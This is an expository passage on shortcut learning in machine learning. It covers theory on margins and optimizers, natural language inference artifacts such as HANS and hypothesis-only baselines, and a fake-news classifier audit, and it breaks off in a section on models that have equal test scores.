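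The theorem requires the number of dimensions to be at least some constant times k·ln(3n), where n is the number of training examples and k is the number of conflicting ones. In the experiment, k is about 100 and k·ln(3n) is about 800. The experiment's 300 dimensions are therefore enough only if the constant is below about 0.4. The share of conflicting examples is also at the theorem's limit of one tenth. The experiment illustrates the mechanism but may not meet the theorem's conditions.

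Log loss does harm by letting margins differ between examples, as long as they all keep growing. A model that uses the shortcut has large margins on aligned examples and smaller ones on conflicting examples. Puli and colleagues proved that in the same linear setting, with fewer dimensions than examples, a model with equal margins on every example must use only the intended feature, so they developed losses that even out margins.

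Neural networks also seem to memorise exceptions to the shortcut. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that a small share of a network's neurons stores these examples. The network can then be accurate on them in training but inaccurate on new exceptions, much like the linear model.

### Why a small group is cheap to fit

Nagarajan and colleagues found a related cause that does not depend on pure noise. They passed images of handwritten digits through a fixed random layer and trained a linear model to separate the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. The smallest weight norm needed to separate the two classes grew as they added training images, probably because larger samples include more unusual digits. They found the same pattern in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles.

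Fitting a small group of images with the intended features takes much smaller weights than fitting the full set. If a shortcut classifies the majority of images, where it agrees with the label, the intended features have to separate only the minority where the two conflict. Nagarajan and colleagues call this difference in weight norms a geometric skew.

Let r be the smallest norm that fits the conflicting group using the intended features alone, divided by the smallest norm that fits all the examples that way. For a shortcut that takes the values +1 and −1, they proved that its weight in the max-margin solution lies between

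1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1.

If r is 0.01, the shortcut's weight is at least 0.8, so flipping the shortcut lowers a margin of 1 to −0.6 or less and changes the answer. If r is 0.9, the weight is at most about 0.11, and a margin of 1 stays positive after the flip. The lower bound is uninformative once r exceeds a quarter. As the correlation strengthens, the conflicting group shrinks and r falls towards zero, so the model relies more on the shortcut. In the paper's digit experiment, accuracy on test images with the shortcut reversed also fell steadily as the correlation in training rose.

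A positive weight on the shortcut does not always cause errors. Puli and colleagues describe a case in which a model uses the shortcut slightly and still gets every test example right. The shortcut changes an answer only if it outweighs everything else in the score.

Training can also stop long before it reaches the max-margin solution. In the case with four kinds of points, one conflicting example would eventually remove the shortcut, but "eventually" can be a very long time. Let u be the contribution of the intended feature to the margin and s that of the shortcut. Aligned examples have a margin of u + s, and conflicting ones u − s. Nagarajan and colleagues used an exponential loss, exp(−margin), which behaves much like the log loss. The aligned examples push s up with a force proportional to a·exp(−u − s), and the conflicting examples push it down with a force proportional to (1 − a)·exp(−u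 + s). The two balance when

s = ½ ln(a/(1 − a)).

This is about 1.1 for 90% agreement and about 3.5 for 99.9%. So the shortcut's contribution settles at a positive value. Its importance relative to the intended feature falls only because u keeps growing, roughly as the logarithm of the training time. Halving that relative importance therefore requires squaring the training time. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a statistical skew and prove a similar bound for a wider class of tasks.

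An experiment on neural networks isolated the effect of the proportion of conflicting examples, those in which the shortcut disagrees with the label. The control dataset contained two copies of every image, one with the shortcut aligned with the label and one with it conflicting. The comparison dataset repeated the aligned copies until they outnumbered the conflicting ones by ten to one. Repeating an image does not change which weights fit the data, so the geometry stayed the same. The networks trained on the repeated data were still more sensitive to changes in the shortcut, both on handwritten digits and on small photographs. The proportion of conflicting examples therefore has an effect separate from how hard those examples are to fit.

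### Predictivity and availability

*Invariant Risk Minimization* and similar accounts mostly explain shortcuts by how well each feature predicts the label. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call this predictivity and distinguish it from availability, which is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input. They generated data in which they could vary the two independently, for instance by making a feature larger without making it more predictive.

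The intended feature alone gave the right label 90% of the time. Because both features were imperfect, even the best possible classifier made some use of the shortcut, so the researchers measured how much more than that a trained network relied on it. When the two features were equally predictive, networks favoured the more available one. When the shortcut was available enough, they favoured it even though it was less predictive, as in one setting where it was right 85% of the time but was 64 times as large as the intended feature. Deeper networks had a stronger bias towards the shortcut than shallow ones in this setting.

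Linear models showed little bias, which seems to contradict the two-feature example with its factor of ten. The results probably differ because the classes in Hermann and colleagues' data overlap. A linear model trained with the log loss then has a finite best set of weights. Making a feature ten times smaller makes its best weight ten times larger, so the feature's size stops mattering once training has converged. In the two-feature example the classes do not overlap, so no finite set of weights is best, and the outcome depends on which direction has the smallest norm.

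Adding one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a clear bias. Hermann and colleagues supported this with a theorem that wide two-layer networks have an availability bias if they use ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero, but not if they are linear. The comparison depends on each feature's scale multiplied by the distance of its class averages from zero. By this measure, a shortcut that is right 85% of the time overtakes a feature that is right 90% of the time once it is about 1.24 times as large. A shortcut that is right 60% of the time would have to be about five times as large. The theorem relies on several approximations and gives the direction of the bias but not its size.

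In images, a feature's availability can depend on its area. Hermann and colleagues trained an 18-layer image network on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label. The larger the circle was relative to the square, the more the network relied on it. At a size ratio of four, the network relied more on the circle even when the square's colour predicted the label better. This may be why backgrounds so often become shortcuts, since they usually cover more of a picture than the object does.

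They also tested this on Waterbirds, where the network relied on the background more than was justified by how well it predicted the label. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background, or making the background colourless each improved accuracy on pictures where the bird and background conflicted. These changes didn't alter the correlation between background and label, so that correlation alone can't explain how much the network used the background.

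### When the intended rule is more complex

In the linear examples, the shortcut was larger than the intended feature. In practice it is often simpler too, since recognizing grass may take only colour and texture, while recognizing a cow takes a combination of parts. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed a small version of this situation from start to end of training.

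Their inputs are lists of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two numbers differ, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). Neither number predicts the label on its own, so the model has to combine them. The third number is the shortcut. It equals the label in all but a share λ of the examples, and a model can use it directly. The remaining d − 3 numbers are noise. The researchers considered a two-layer ReLU network trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a fresh random batch of examples.

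They proved that the network learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. In a very short opening phase, the weights in the two layers align so that they reinforce each other's growth along the shortcut. The shortcut then grows until it determines nearly all the answers. Its growth then slows, because the aligned examples have large margins and contribute little to the loss. This also weakens the signal for learning XOR, because most of the examples the network could learn the rule from are already classified correctly. By the time a network without the shortcut would have learned XOR, this network's accuracy approaches 100% on aligned examples and 0% on conflicting ones as d grows.

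The theorem requires small starting weights, large batches and a sufficiently wide network. Its most restrictive condition is that λ must shrink faster than 1/log(d), so conflicting examples become rarer as the inputs get longer. If λ stays constant, the proof no longer rules out that the network learns XOR later. In simulations with 100 dimensions and a large enough λ, the network did learn XOR later. Some neurons specialised in XOR, but others kept the shortcut even when the network classified both groups correctly.

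LaBonte and Muthukumar also worked out a simplified case with a single neuron, in which the intended feature grows at the rate

2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ).

This is about 0.40 when 10% of the examples conflict and 0.014 when 0.1% do, so learning is nearly 30 times slower in the second case. The formula is an idealisation, and the full network with a constant λ is still unsolved. But it suggests that a few conflicting examples can be enough in principle to teach the intended rule, but too few to teach it within an ordinary training run.

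### More data can remove a shortcut or add one

If conflicting examples are rare but present, a larger dataset contains more of them. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to predict when this helps. They treat learning as compression: the best rule is the one that gives the shortest complete description of the training labels. The length of that description is

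bits to describe the rule + N × bits per label that the rule leaves unexplained,

where N is the number of examples. The first cost is fixed, and the second grows with the dataset. A simple rule with many exceptions is therefore cheap for a small dataset and expensive for a large one.

Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and the intended rule takes 2,000. If the shortcut is right 90% of the time, correcting its errors takes about 0.47 bits per label, so after about 4,050 examples the intended rule is shorter than the shortcut plus its corrections. If the shortcut is right 99% of the time, the corrections take about 0.08 bits per label, and the switch comes at about 23,500 examples. If the shortcut is always right in the data, as the ground was for the cows and camels, it needs no corrections and remains shorter however many examples are added.

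The same reasoning implies that more data can do harm. A dataset may contain a complicated cue that predicts the label better than the intended rule does. For instance, each hospital might leave its own faint marks on its scans, and disease rates might differ between hospitals. In a small dataset, describing these marks takes more bits than they save in encoding the labels. As the dataset grows, the savings eventually exceed the bits needed to describe the marks, and the preferred rule changes from the intended one to one that works only at the hospitals in the dataset. The intended rule gives the shortest total description at dataset sizes between this switch and the earlier one.

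Marty and colleagues tested both predictions on images of handwritten digits, where the task was to tell whether a digit was below or above five. They coloured the digits to provide a simple shortcut. For the complicated cue, they added small watermarks from a set of random patterns, which a network had to learn one by one. As the number of training images increased, networks trained on the coloured digits switched from using colour to using shape, and those trained on the watermarked digits switched from shape to watermarks. The switch to watermarks required more images when there were more patterns to learn. Across all the variations, the predicted and observed dataset sizes at the switch had a correlation of 0.976.

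The predictions themselves depended on measurements from neural networks. To measure how many bits a rule takes to describe, the researchers trained networks on data in which only one feature was informative and recorded how quickly they learned it. "Simple" here means "quick to learn from few examples", so the test shows that how quickly networks learn each feature separately predicts which one they rely on when both are available. It does not explain why colour is quicker to learn than shape. The networks also switched between features gradually, often using both for a while, whereas the theory predicts a sudden change.

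### The choice of optimizer

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. Plain SGD changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, so the model learns features with large gradients fastest. Adam, the most common alternative, divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, which gives features with small gradients a better chance of being learned. Muon, a newer optimizer used to train the language model DeepSeek-V4, treats a layer's weights as a matrix and makes each step about equally large in every direction the gradient contains.

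If training favours shortcuts because they have larger gradients, models trained with Adam or Muon should rely on them less. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, found this for Adam. They added a red patch to images of the digit 0 and a green patch to images of 1 and 2, then swapped the colours at test time. A two-layer network trained with Adam got 86% of the test images right, against 66.6% with SGD. The SGD network's answers matched those of a linear model in 95.5% of cases, against 84% for the Adam network, so SGD had learned something closer to a linear rule. They also proved that, on artificial data, a simplified version of Adam learns a bent boundary between the classes where gradient descent learns a straight one.

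A harder task joined a digit to a picture of a car or a truck. The vehicle always determined the label, and the digit agreed with it 95% of the time. Worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst, was 14.2% with Adam and 0.8% with SGD. Adam did better, but both networks still failed on pictures where the digit and vehicle disagreed. When the researchers retrained only the last layer on balanced data, worst-group accuracy rose to 84.7% with Adam and 71.0% with SGD, so the earlier layers already contained much of the information about the vehicle. A network can therefore learn the intended feature and still not use it. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) reports a similar advantage over SGD for Muon and Adam, although average accuracy was about the same for all the optimizers.

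Which optimizer favours the shortcut less can depend on how prominent the shortcut is. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) added a single bright pixel to images of handwritten digits, at a different position for each digit, so that either the pixel or the shape was enough to identify the label. Models trained with SGD relied on the shape for longer, while those trained with Muon began using the pixel earlier and eventually relied on it more than on the shape. When the researchers made the pixel brighter, the models trained with Muon continued to rely on the shape more than those trained with SGD did. Models trained with Adam could also do worse than those trained with SGD.

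Their theory of simplified linear networks explains the reversal. Gradient descent learns features one at a time, strongest first, while a simplified form of Muon learns them all at the same speed. Learning the strongest feature first helps if that feature is the intended one and hurts if it is the shortcut. With a faint pixel, the digit's shape was the stronger feature, so SGD's simplicity bias favoured the intended rule. Neither optimizer is safer in general, because the outcome depends on which feature is stronger in the data.

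An optimizer's settings also matter. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) found that larger step sizes made networks less dependent on shortcuts across various datasets and architectures. Puli and colleagues studied a task of recognizing blond hair in celebrity photographs, where gender was the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy changed by more than 20 percentage points as they varied the step size and the weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They suggest that large values of both keep margins from growing without limit, which reduces the benefit of using the shortcut.

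### What the theory does not cover

Most of these theorems concern linear models or two-layer networks, and several apply only to very wide networks whose weights stay close to their random starting values. They also assume that the model receives the intended feature and the shortcut as separate inputs. In a photograph, both are spread over the same pixels, and a network has to learn to extract them. Nagarajan and colleagues deliberately excluded complications such as entangled features and shortcuts with many possible values, and noted that each can cause failures of its own.

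The theories also can't yet predict which feature of a natural image a network will learn most easily. In the linear model, a feature's strength is a known number. For Waterbirds, Fazla and Hashemi leave strength undefined and infer from the training curves that the background is stronger. Hermann and colleagues likewise infer that a feature is more available when a network uses it more than its predictivity justifies. Both methods can identify a shortcut after training, and changing the size or colour of a background can test a particular explanation. But neither method can predict, before training on a new dataset, whether a network will learn the shortcut.

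The theorems also don't account for pretraining. They assume that a model starts from zero or from small random weights, while developers often start from a network already trained on a large dataset. Such a network may represent animals as readily as it represents grass. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining could let a model adopt complex rules after fewer new examples. The model could then switch to the intended rule sooner, but by the same logic it could also switch sooner to a complicated cue that works only within the dataset.

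## Why does a held-out test set fail to reveal the shortcut?

The classifier that used the ground to tell cows from camels passed its held-out test because the ground matched the animal in every photograph. Most real datasets contain a few examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, so a model that relies on it loses some accuracy even on the held-out set. But the loss is usually small, and a slight gain on the other examples can offset it.

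A random held-out set estimates how often a model will be right on new examples from the same source, and a larger set makes that estimate more precise. For a model that is right 95.55% of the time, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is about 0.65 percentage points with 1,000 test examples and about 0.07 with 100,000. Neither set shows how the model would do on a different mix of examples.

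### Two models with the same score

If r is the share of aligned examples in a test set, then

accuracy = r × accuracy on aligned examples + (1 − r) × accuracy on conflicting examples.

Suppose r is 0.95. Model A relies mainly on the shortcut and gets 99% of the aligned examples and 30% of the conflicting ones right. Model B ignores the shortcut and gets 95.55% of each right. Their held-out scores are identical, because 0.95 × 99 + 0.05 × 30 = 95.55. They separate only when r changes:

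| Share of aligned examples | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 (the original source) | 95.55% | 95.55% |
| 0.5 | 64.5% | 95.55% |
| 0.05 | 33.45% | 95.55% |

When r is 0.95, a model that scores 95.55% could have any accuracy from 11% to 100% on the conflicting examples. The wrong model can also score higher, because one point of accuracy on the aligned examples raises the score as much as 19 points on the conflicting ones. If further training raised model A's accuracy on aligned examples from 99% to 99.5%, it would score about 96% and beat model B, while still getting 70% of the conflicting examples wrong.

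The held-out set contains evidence against model A. Out of 1,000 test examples, about 50 conflict with the shortcut, and A gets about 35 of these wrong while B gets about two. But each model makes about 45 errors in total, and the total doesn't show which examples each model got wrong. A developer who already suspects the shortcut can score the conflicting examples separately from the rest. A larger test set then helps, because it contains more conflicting examples. If r is 1, as it was for the cows and camels, a test set of any size contains no conflicting examples.

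Hu, Sang and colleagues (2021) produced a gap of this kind in *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data*. They trained six image networks to label photographs of celebrities by gender, using training data in which hair colour was correlated with gender. The networks averaged 99.1% on held-out photographs from the same source, but only 28.3% on photographs where the correlation had changed. Guessing would have given 50%, so the networks must have been using hair colour. Their scores on the held-out test were within 1.1 points of each other, while their scores on the second test were spread over 15 points, and the network that came first on the held-out test came fifth on the second.

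### Judging two sentences by reading one

Some of the clearest early demonstrations in language came from natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 pairs, takes its premises from photo captions. For each caption, paid workers wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true, and one that was definitely not true. MultiNLI later used the same method with premises from several genres, including fiction and telephone calls.

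The label describes the relation between a premise and a hypothesis, so the hypothesis alone shouldn't reveal it. For *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67% of the SNLI test set right and about 53% of MultiNLI, compared with about 35% for always giving the most common label.

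The classifier could do this because the workers had quick ways of writing each kind of sentence. To write a contradiction, they often added a negation or had somebody sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. To write an entailment, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". To write a neutral sentence, they added a purpose or a detail, which also made it longer. The instructions may have encouraged these habits. Their example premise was about two dogs running through a field, and the sample answers included "There are animals outdoors" for entailment and puppies running "to catch a stick" for neutral. "Animal" and "outdoors" became strong signs of entailment.

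*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, a 2025 paper, reports that the phrase "nobody is" occurred only in contradictions. Gururangan and colleagues point out that such patterns don't make any single example wrong. The fault is in how often each kind of sentence occurs, so checking the pairs one by one would not uncover it. Deleting the giveaways can create new ones. If someone removes every contradiction containing "no", the word remains mostly in neutral and entailed sentences and becomes a clue to those labels instead.

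Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tried the same test on ten datasets. On six of them, their hypothesis-only network did better than always guessing the most common label. Other researchers had generated one of those six automatically from existing annotations, so clues don't come only from people writing sentences to order. On that dataset the network scored 86.6%, above the best published result of 80.6%.

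Replacing the workers with language models made the clues stronger. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave three language models nearly the same instructions that the SNLI workers received. A classifier given only the hypotheses correctly labeled 86% to 96% of the resulting examples, compared with 72% of SNLI's. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, mostly in hypotheses that contradicted what the caption said people were doing.

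Proebsting and Poliak also used GPT-4's pairs to test the classifier trained on SNLI hypotheses. It got 88% right, more than on SNLI. Testing on new data therefore may not expose a shortcut, because people or programs that follow the same instructions may reproduce the same clues.

### What a partial-input baseline can prove

A classifier that receives only the hypothesis is a partial-input baseline, a model given only part of the input that the task is supposed to require. Similar baselines for other tasks include models that answer questions about images without receiving the images. If such a baseline does well, the dataset contains a clue in the part of the input that the baseline receives. Models that receive the whole input may or may not use that clue. *Beyond Leaderboards*, a 2020 survey, takes a high baseline score to suggest that they do, while *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026)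 says that the score shows only that the clue exists.

To test whether full models use the clues, Gururangan and colleagues divided each test set into easy examples, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three networks trained on both sentences scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. With the easy examples as the aligned ones, the aligned-share formula gives 0.67 × 93.4 + 0.33 × 72.7 ≈ 86.6%, which matches the reported overall score of 86.5% apart from rounding.

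They concluded that such networks rely heavily on clues in the hypothesis. The gap of about 21 points is consistent with that, but a network that always gave the same answers as the hypothesis-only classifier would have got every hard example wrong. This one got nearly three-quarters of them right, so it must also have used the premise. Some hard examples may also be difficult for unrelated reasons, which would widen the gap even without a shortcut.

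A more direct test is to change the input and see whether the answer changes. *Auditing Failure Attribution* moves a clue while leaving the rest of the input alone, so any change in the answer comes from the clue. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) describes a related test for sentence pairs, using altered examples to check whether a model trained on both sentences is ignoring the premise.

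A low score from a partial-input baseline proves even less than a high one. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed this by planting a trivial pattern in SNLI that no such baseline could find. They added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, and let the combination determine the label:

| Code word in the premise | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
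|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | F | D |
| C | D | B | F |
| E | F | D | B |

The table's columns give the code word in the hypothesis. B, D and F each occur once under each label, so a model that sees only the hypothesis learns nothing about the label from the code word. The same is true of A, C and E for a model that sees only the premise. A model that sees both can predict the label from the pair of code words and score 100% without understanding either sentence.

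They then looked for such patterns in the real SNLI data. A classifier built on BERT, a widely used pretrained language model, scored 70.1% from the hypothesis alone. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, which cut the number of errors by 15%. For instance, a person would not consider the noun "camera" and the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" enough to decide the answer, but the classifier answered "contradiction", apparently because people in the training captions smile at cameras.

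A baseline can also fail because it is too weak to use information in its input. One of the ten datasets that Poliak and colleagues tested is about what pronouns refer to. It pairs the premise "People raise dogs because they are obedient" with the hypothesis "People raise dogs because dogs are obedient". A person could judge that hypothesis without the premise, but the hypothesis-only network did no better than guessing on this dataset.

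Researchers still sometimes treat a baseline's failure as proof that a dataset has no shortcuts. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports that two language models scored only 21 to 29% when given the hypothesis alone, below the 33.3% it gives for guessing. It concludes that the dataset is robust against simple clues and that models have to reason about both sentences. The result is evidence against obvious clues in the hypothesis, but it doesn't rule out patterns that involve both sentences, like the code words or the camera.

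### HANS and the overlap rule

Word overlap is one pattern that involves both sentences. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models were answering "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis also appeared in the premise. This rule gives the right answer when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong answer if the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge".

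They checked the rule against MultiNLI's 392,702 training pairs. Where it applied, it gave the right answer in 2,158 cases and the wrong one in 261, so it was right 89% of the time. About half of the 261 had a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model could handle them with a second shortcut. The conflicting pairs are also so rare that, in a test set with the same proportions, a model that got every one of them wrong would lose less than 0.07 percentage points of accuracy.

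McCoy and colleagues therefore built a test called HANS with as many conflicting pairs as aligned ones. They wrote 30 sentence templates and generated 1,000 pairs from each. The templates cover the overlap rule and two narrower versions of it. The first version treats any unbroken stretch of the premise as true, so that "The doctor near the actor danced" would imply "The actor danced". The second does the same for complete clauses, so that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply "The artist slept".

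Four models trained on MultiNLI did well on its test set and were nearly always right on the aligned half of HANS. On the conflicting half, where guessing would give 50%, most of their scores were below 10%. BERT did best on conflicting pairs overall, but it scored 0% on those that only swapped the subject and object. Crowd workers also found the test hard, averaging 76%, but they were about as accurate on conflicting pairs (77%) as on aligned ones (75%), so their errors did not come from the overlap rule.

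The researchers then retrained the models with 30,000 additional pairs built like those in HANS. BERT did very well on HANS after this, and its MultiNLI score rose from 84.1% to 84.4%. Some of the improvement on HANS may have come from learning the templates, since BERT still failed on some types of sentence that the researchers had left out of the additional data. Even so, the held-out score barely changed despite a large change in how BERT handled overlapping sentences.

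*UNMASK* compares two BERT models, and the one with the higher held-out score did worse on the conflicting overlap pairs in HANS. The model trained in the usual way scored 84.6% on MultiNLI and 9.5% on those pairs. The model trained to avoid shortcuts that the *UNMASK* method had found scored 83.7% and 54.3%. The HANS figures vary widely between training runs, but a developer choosing by MultiNLI alone would have picked the first model.

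### How recent models do

HANS is now mostly of historical interest as a test of the strongest language models. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4, with no examples in its prompt, correctly answered 100% of the conflicting pairs for the overlap rule, 73.5% for the second rule and 80% for the third. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA2-Chat scored 42.2%, 6.0% and 0.8% on the same three sets.

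Examples in the prompt could make this better or worse. When Yuan and colleagues added three examples from MultiNLI, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the conflicting overlap pairs fell from 83.8% to 38.7%. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found that even one example greatly improved the results of models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The results may differ partly because their examples came from the same benchmark as the test, whereas MultiNLI examples mostly agree with the overlap rule, but the models also differed. Small models can still do badly. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3 1B scored 52.3% on HANS, which is close to guessing.

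In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight more recent language models on 368 sentence pairs that none of them could have seen. The premises came mostly from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote most of the hypotheses, some in the style of MultiNLI and some under instructions to avoid that dataset's best-known clues. All eight models scored between 93% and 98% on the pairs without those clues, so they didn't need the clues to draw the inference.

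The models could also use the clues. The researchers deleted all the nouns and measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained. For example, if guessing gives 33% accuracy and a model falls from 99% to 66%, it keeps half its advantage. The models kept 50 to 75% on the MultiNLI-style pairs and 37 to 57% on the others, and each model kept more on the MultiNLI-style pairs. When the researchers instead kept only nouns and verbs, which removes words such as "not" and "never", all seven models tested this way kept more on the other pairs. Most pairs had only one human checker, and the clue-free hypotheses were longer, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

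A model can therefore score high on MultiNLI through real inference, through clues, or through a mixture of the two. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis argue that deleting words is a better test of what a benchmark can distinguish than of whether a model understands language.

### The fake-news audit

The researchers who studied sentence pairs could build conflicting examples because they knew the right answers. This is harder to do for news, because deciding whether an article is true takes evidence from outside the text. Even so, classifiers that read only the text often score above 98% on a widely used collection of real and fake articles. Verma (2026) investigated why in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* and released the code.

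The collection's 21,417 real articles all come from the news agency Reuters, and its 23,481 fake ones come from websites that fact-checkers had flagged. The label therefore also indicates whether Reuters published the article. Verma measured performance mainly with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged articles that really are fake) and recall (the share of fake articles that the classifier flags). A perfect F1 is 1.

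Each article also has a subject field, and the real and fake articles have no subjects in common. Another partial-input baseline, a classifier given only this field, had an F1 of 1.000, so a model that takes the subject field as an input can solve the benchmark without using the article text.

With the subject field removed, a simple linear classifier reached an F1 of 0.9935 on the text. Verma then removed two other leaks. The agency's name appeared in 99.2% of the real articles and almost none of the fake ones, and 19.4% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training set. Removing both lowered F1 only to 0.9814.

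The duplicates are ordinary leakage. Removing only the duplicates lowered the score by 0.7 points, so the classifier would have got nearly all of those articles right anyway. The agency's name is a shortcut, but only one of many. When Verma deleted the 1,000 words with the most influence on the classifier, F1 was still 0.926. Words typical of newswire reports, such as "said" and the days of the week, marked an article as real, while "video" and "featured image" marked it as fake. Verma concluded that the classifier had learned a difference in editorial style spread over too many words to delete.

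### New topics and a different share of fakes

Verma next trained on articles from one set of subjects and tested on articles from another. The real articles in the training set came from the politics section and those in the test set from world news. F1 for the best linear classifier fell from 0.9905 to 0.8067. But the share of fake articles also fell, from 46% to 12%, and F1 depends on that share.

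Error rates calculated from Verma's figures show that most of the fall in F1 came from the change in the proportion of fake articles, and the rest from a real loss of accuracy. On the new subjects, the classifier missed 5.0% of the fake articles and wrongly flagged about 5.5% of the real ones, compared with 1.2% and 0.6% on the random split. Because only 12% of the articles on the new subjects were fake, there were many false alarms relative to the fakes caught, and precision dropped to 0.70. With the same error rates and 46% fakes, precision and F1 would both be about 0.94.

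Verma repeated the comparison with DistilBERT, a pretrained network much more powerful than the linear classifier. The validation scores in the table come from articles that Verma set aside from the training subjects and used to choose the final model.

| | Linear, random split | Linear, new subjects | DistilBERT, random split | DistilBERT, new subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation F1 | 0.9924 | 0.9928 | 0.9992 | 0.9995 |
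| Test F1 | 0.9905 | 0.8067 | 0.9993 | 0.2592 |
| Test F1 with 46% fakes | 0.9905 | 0.9427 | 0.9993 | 0.6886 |
| Real articles flagged as fake | 0.6% | 5.5% | under 0.1% | 77% |

DistilBERT did better than the linear classifier on the random split but much worse on new subjects, where it flagged about three-quarters of the real articles as fake. Yet its validation score was higher on the new-subject split than on the random split. Five training runs with different random seeds showed the same pattern, with an average F1 of 0.9999 on validation and 0.26 on test. Validation could not have revealed the problem because the validation articles came from the same subjects as the training articles.

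A badly placed threshold caused part of DistilBERT's failure. A randomly chosen fake article still received a higher fake score than a randomly chosen real one 96.5% of the time, compared with 98.7% for the linear classifier. With the best possible threshold, DistilBERT's F1 on the new subjects would have been 0.80, but finding that threshold requires labelled articles on those subjects. Verma also relies on average precision, which fell by 12.9 points for DistilBERT and 5.2 for the linear classifier, and wrongly describes it as unaffected by the share of fakes. However, the error rates and the F1 scores at equal proportions support the same ranking.

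Verma concludes that the more powerful model exploited the shortcut more efficiently. The results fit that explanation, but they come from one pretrained model with one training recipe. Verma also stripped punctuation and digits from the linear classifier's text but not from DistilBERT's. Verma considers this difference an advantage for DistilBERT, and so not a possible cause of its worse result. But punctuation is part of a publisher's style, so keeping it may have given DistilBERT more of the shortcut to learn.

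### Splitting by source

Splitting the data by date revealed almost nothing, because once Verma had allowed for the share of fakes, both models did about as well on later articles as on a random sample. Presumably the publishers had kept the same style. Splitting by subject didn't remove the main shortcut either, because every real article in the test set still came from Reuters and a rule that recognised Reuters's style would have worked. The fall in accuracy on that split therefore reflects only the cues that changed with the subject.

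To break the link with publishers, Verma trained the models on the whole collection and tested them on the 1,267 statements in the test part of LIAR, a collection of short political statements checked by the website PolitiFact. All three models came close to guessing, giving a false statement a higher fake score than a true one only 54 to 57% of the time. They were all less accurate than answering "real" every time, which would be right 56% of the time. This is good evidence that the models had not learned a general way to recognise falsehood. It is weaker evidence about the role of publishers, because the LIAR statements average 18 words and the articles about 415, so the format changed along with the source.

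A source-disjoint split avoids that problem by keeping the format the same and putting all of a publisher's articles in either the training set or the test set, so a model can't succeed by recognising publishers it saw in training. Verma recommends reporting a split by topic or source alongside the random one. This collection doesn't allow a proper source-disjoint split, because all its real articles come from one agency and it doesn't record which websites published the fake ones.

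Even with many publishers, holding some out for testing exposes only a reliance on cues that differ between publishers. If most reliable newspapers write like Reuters and most unreliable websites don't, a classifier that judges by style will also do well on publishers it has never seen. Distinguishing style from truth requires true and false articles from the same publisher. Verma suggests using articles that an outlet later retracted or corrected.

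## Do models with equal test scores behave alike on new data?

A held-out test can't distinguish between two rules that agree on nearly every example from the training source. If training sometimes produces one rule and sometimes the other, a developer could train a model twice and get two models that score the same but behave differently on other data. D'Amour and colleagues looked for this in models that use photographs, medical images, text, health records and genetic data. They retrained each model many times, changing only details that should not matter, usually the random seed. Held-out scores hardly changed, but performance on new kinds of data often did.

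### Early case counts and the peak of an epidemic

Their simplest example involves no neural network. A standard epidemic model divides a population of N people into S who can still catch the disease, I who are infected, and the rest, who have recovered. It has two unknown numbers. The transmission rate β is how many people an infected person infects per day while everyone else is susceptible, and D is the average number of days an infection lasts. The number of infected people changes at the rate

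dI/dt = β·I·(S/N) − I/D,

where the first term counts new infections and the second counts recoveries. At the start almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate

β − 1/D.

Early case counts therefore determine this difference but not β and D separately. Yet the peak depends on both. Infections stop rising when β·S/N equals 1/D, and the share of the population infected at that moment is

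1 − (1 + ln R)/R,

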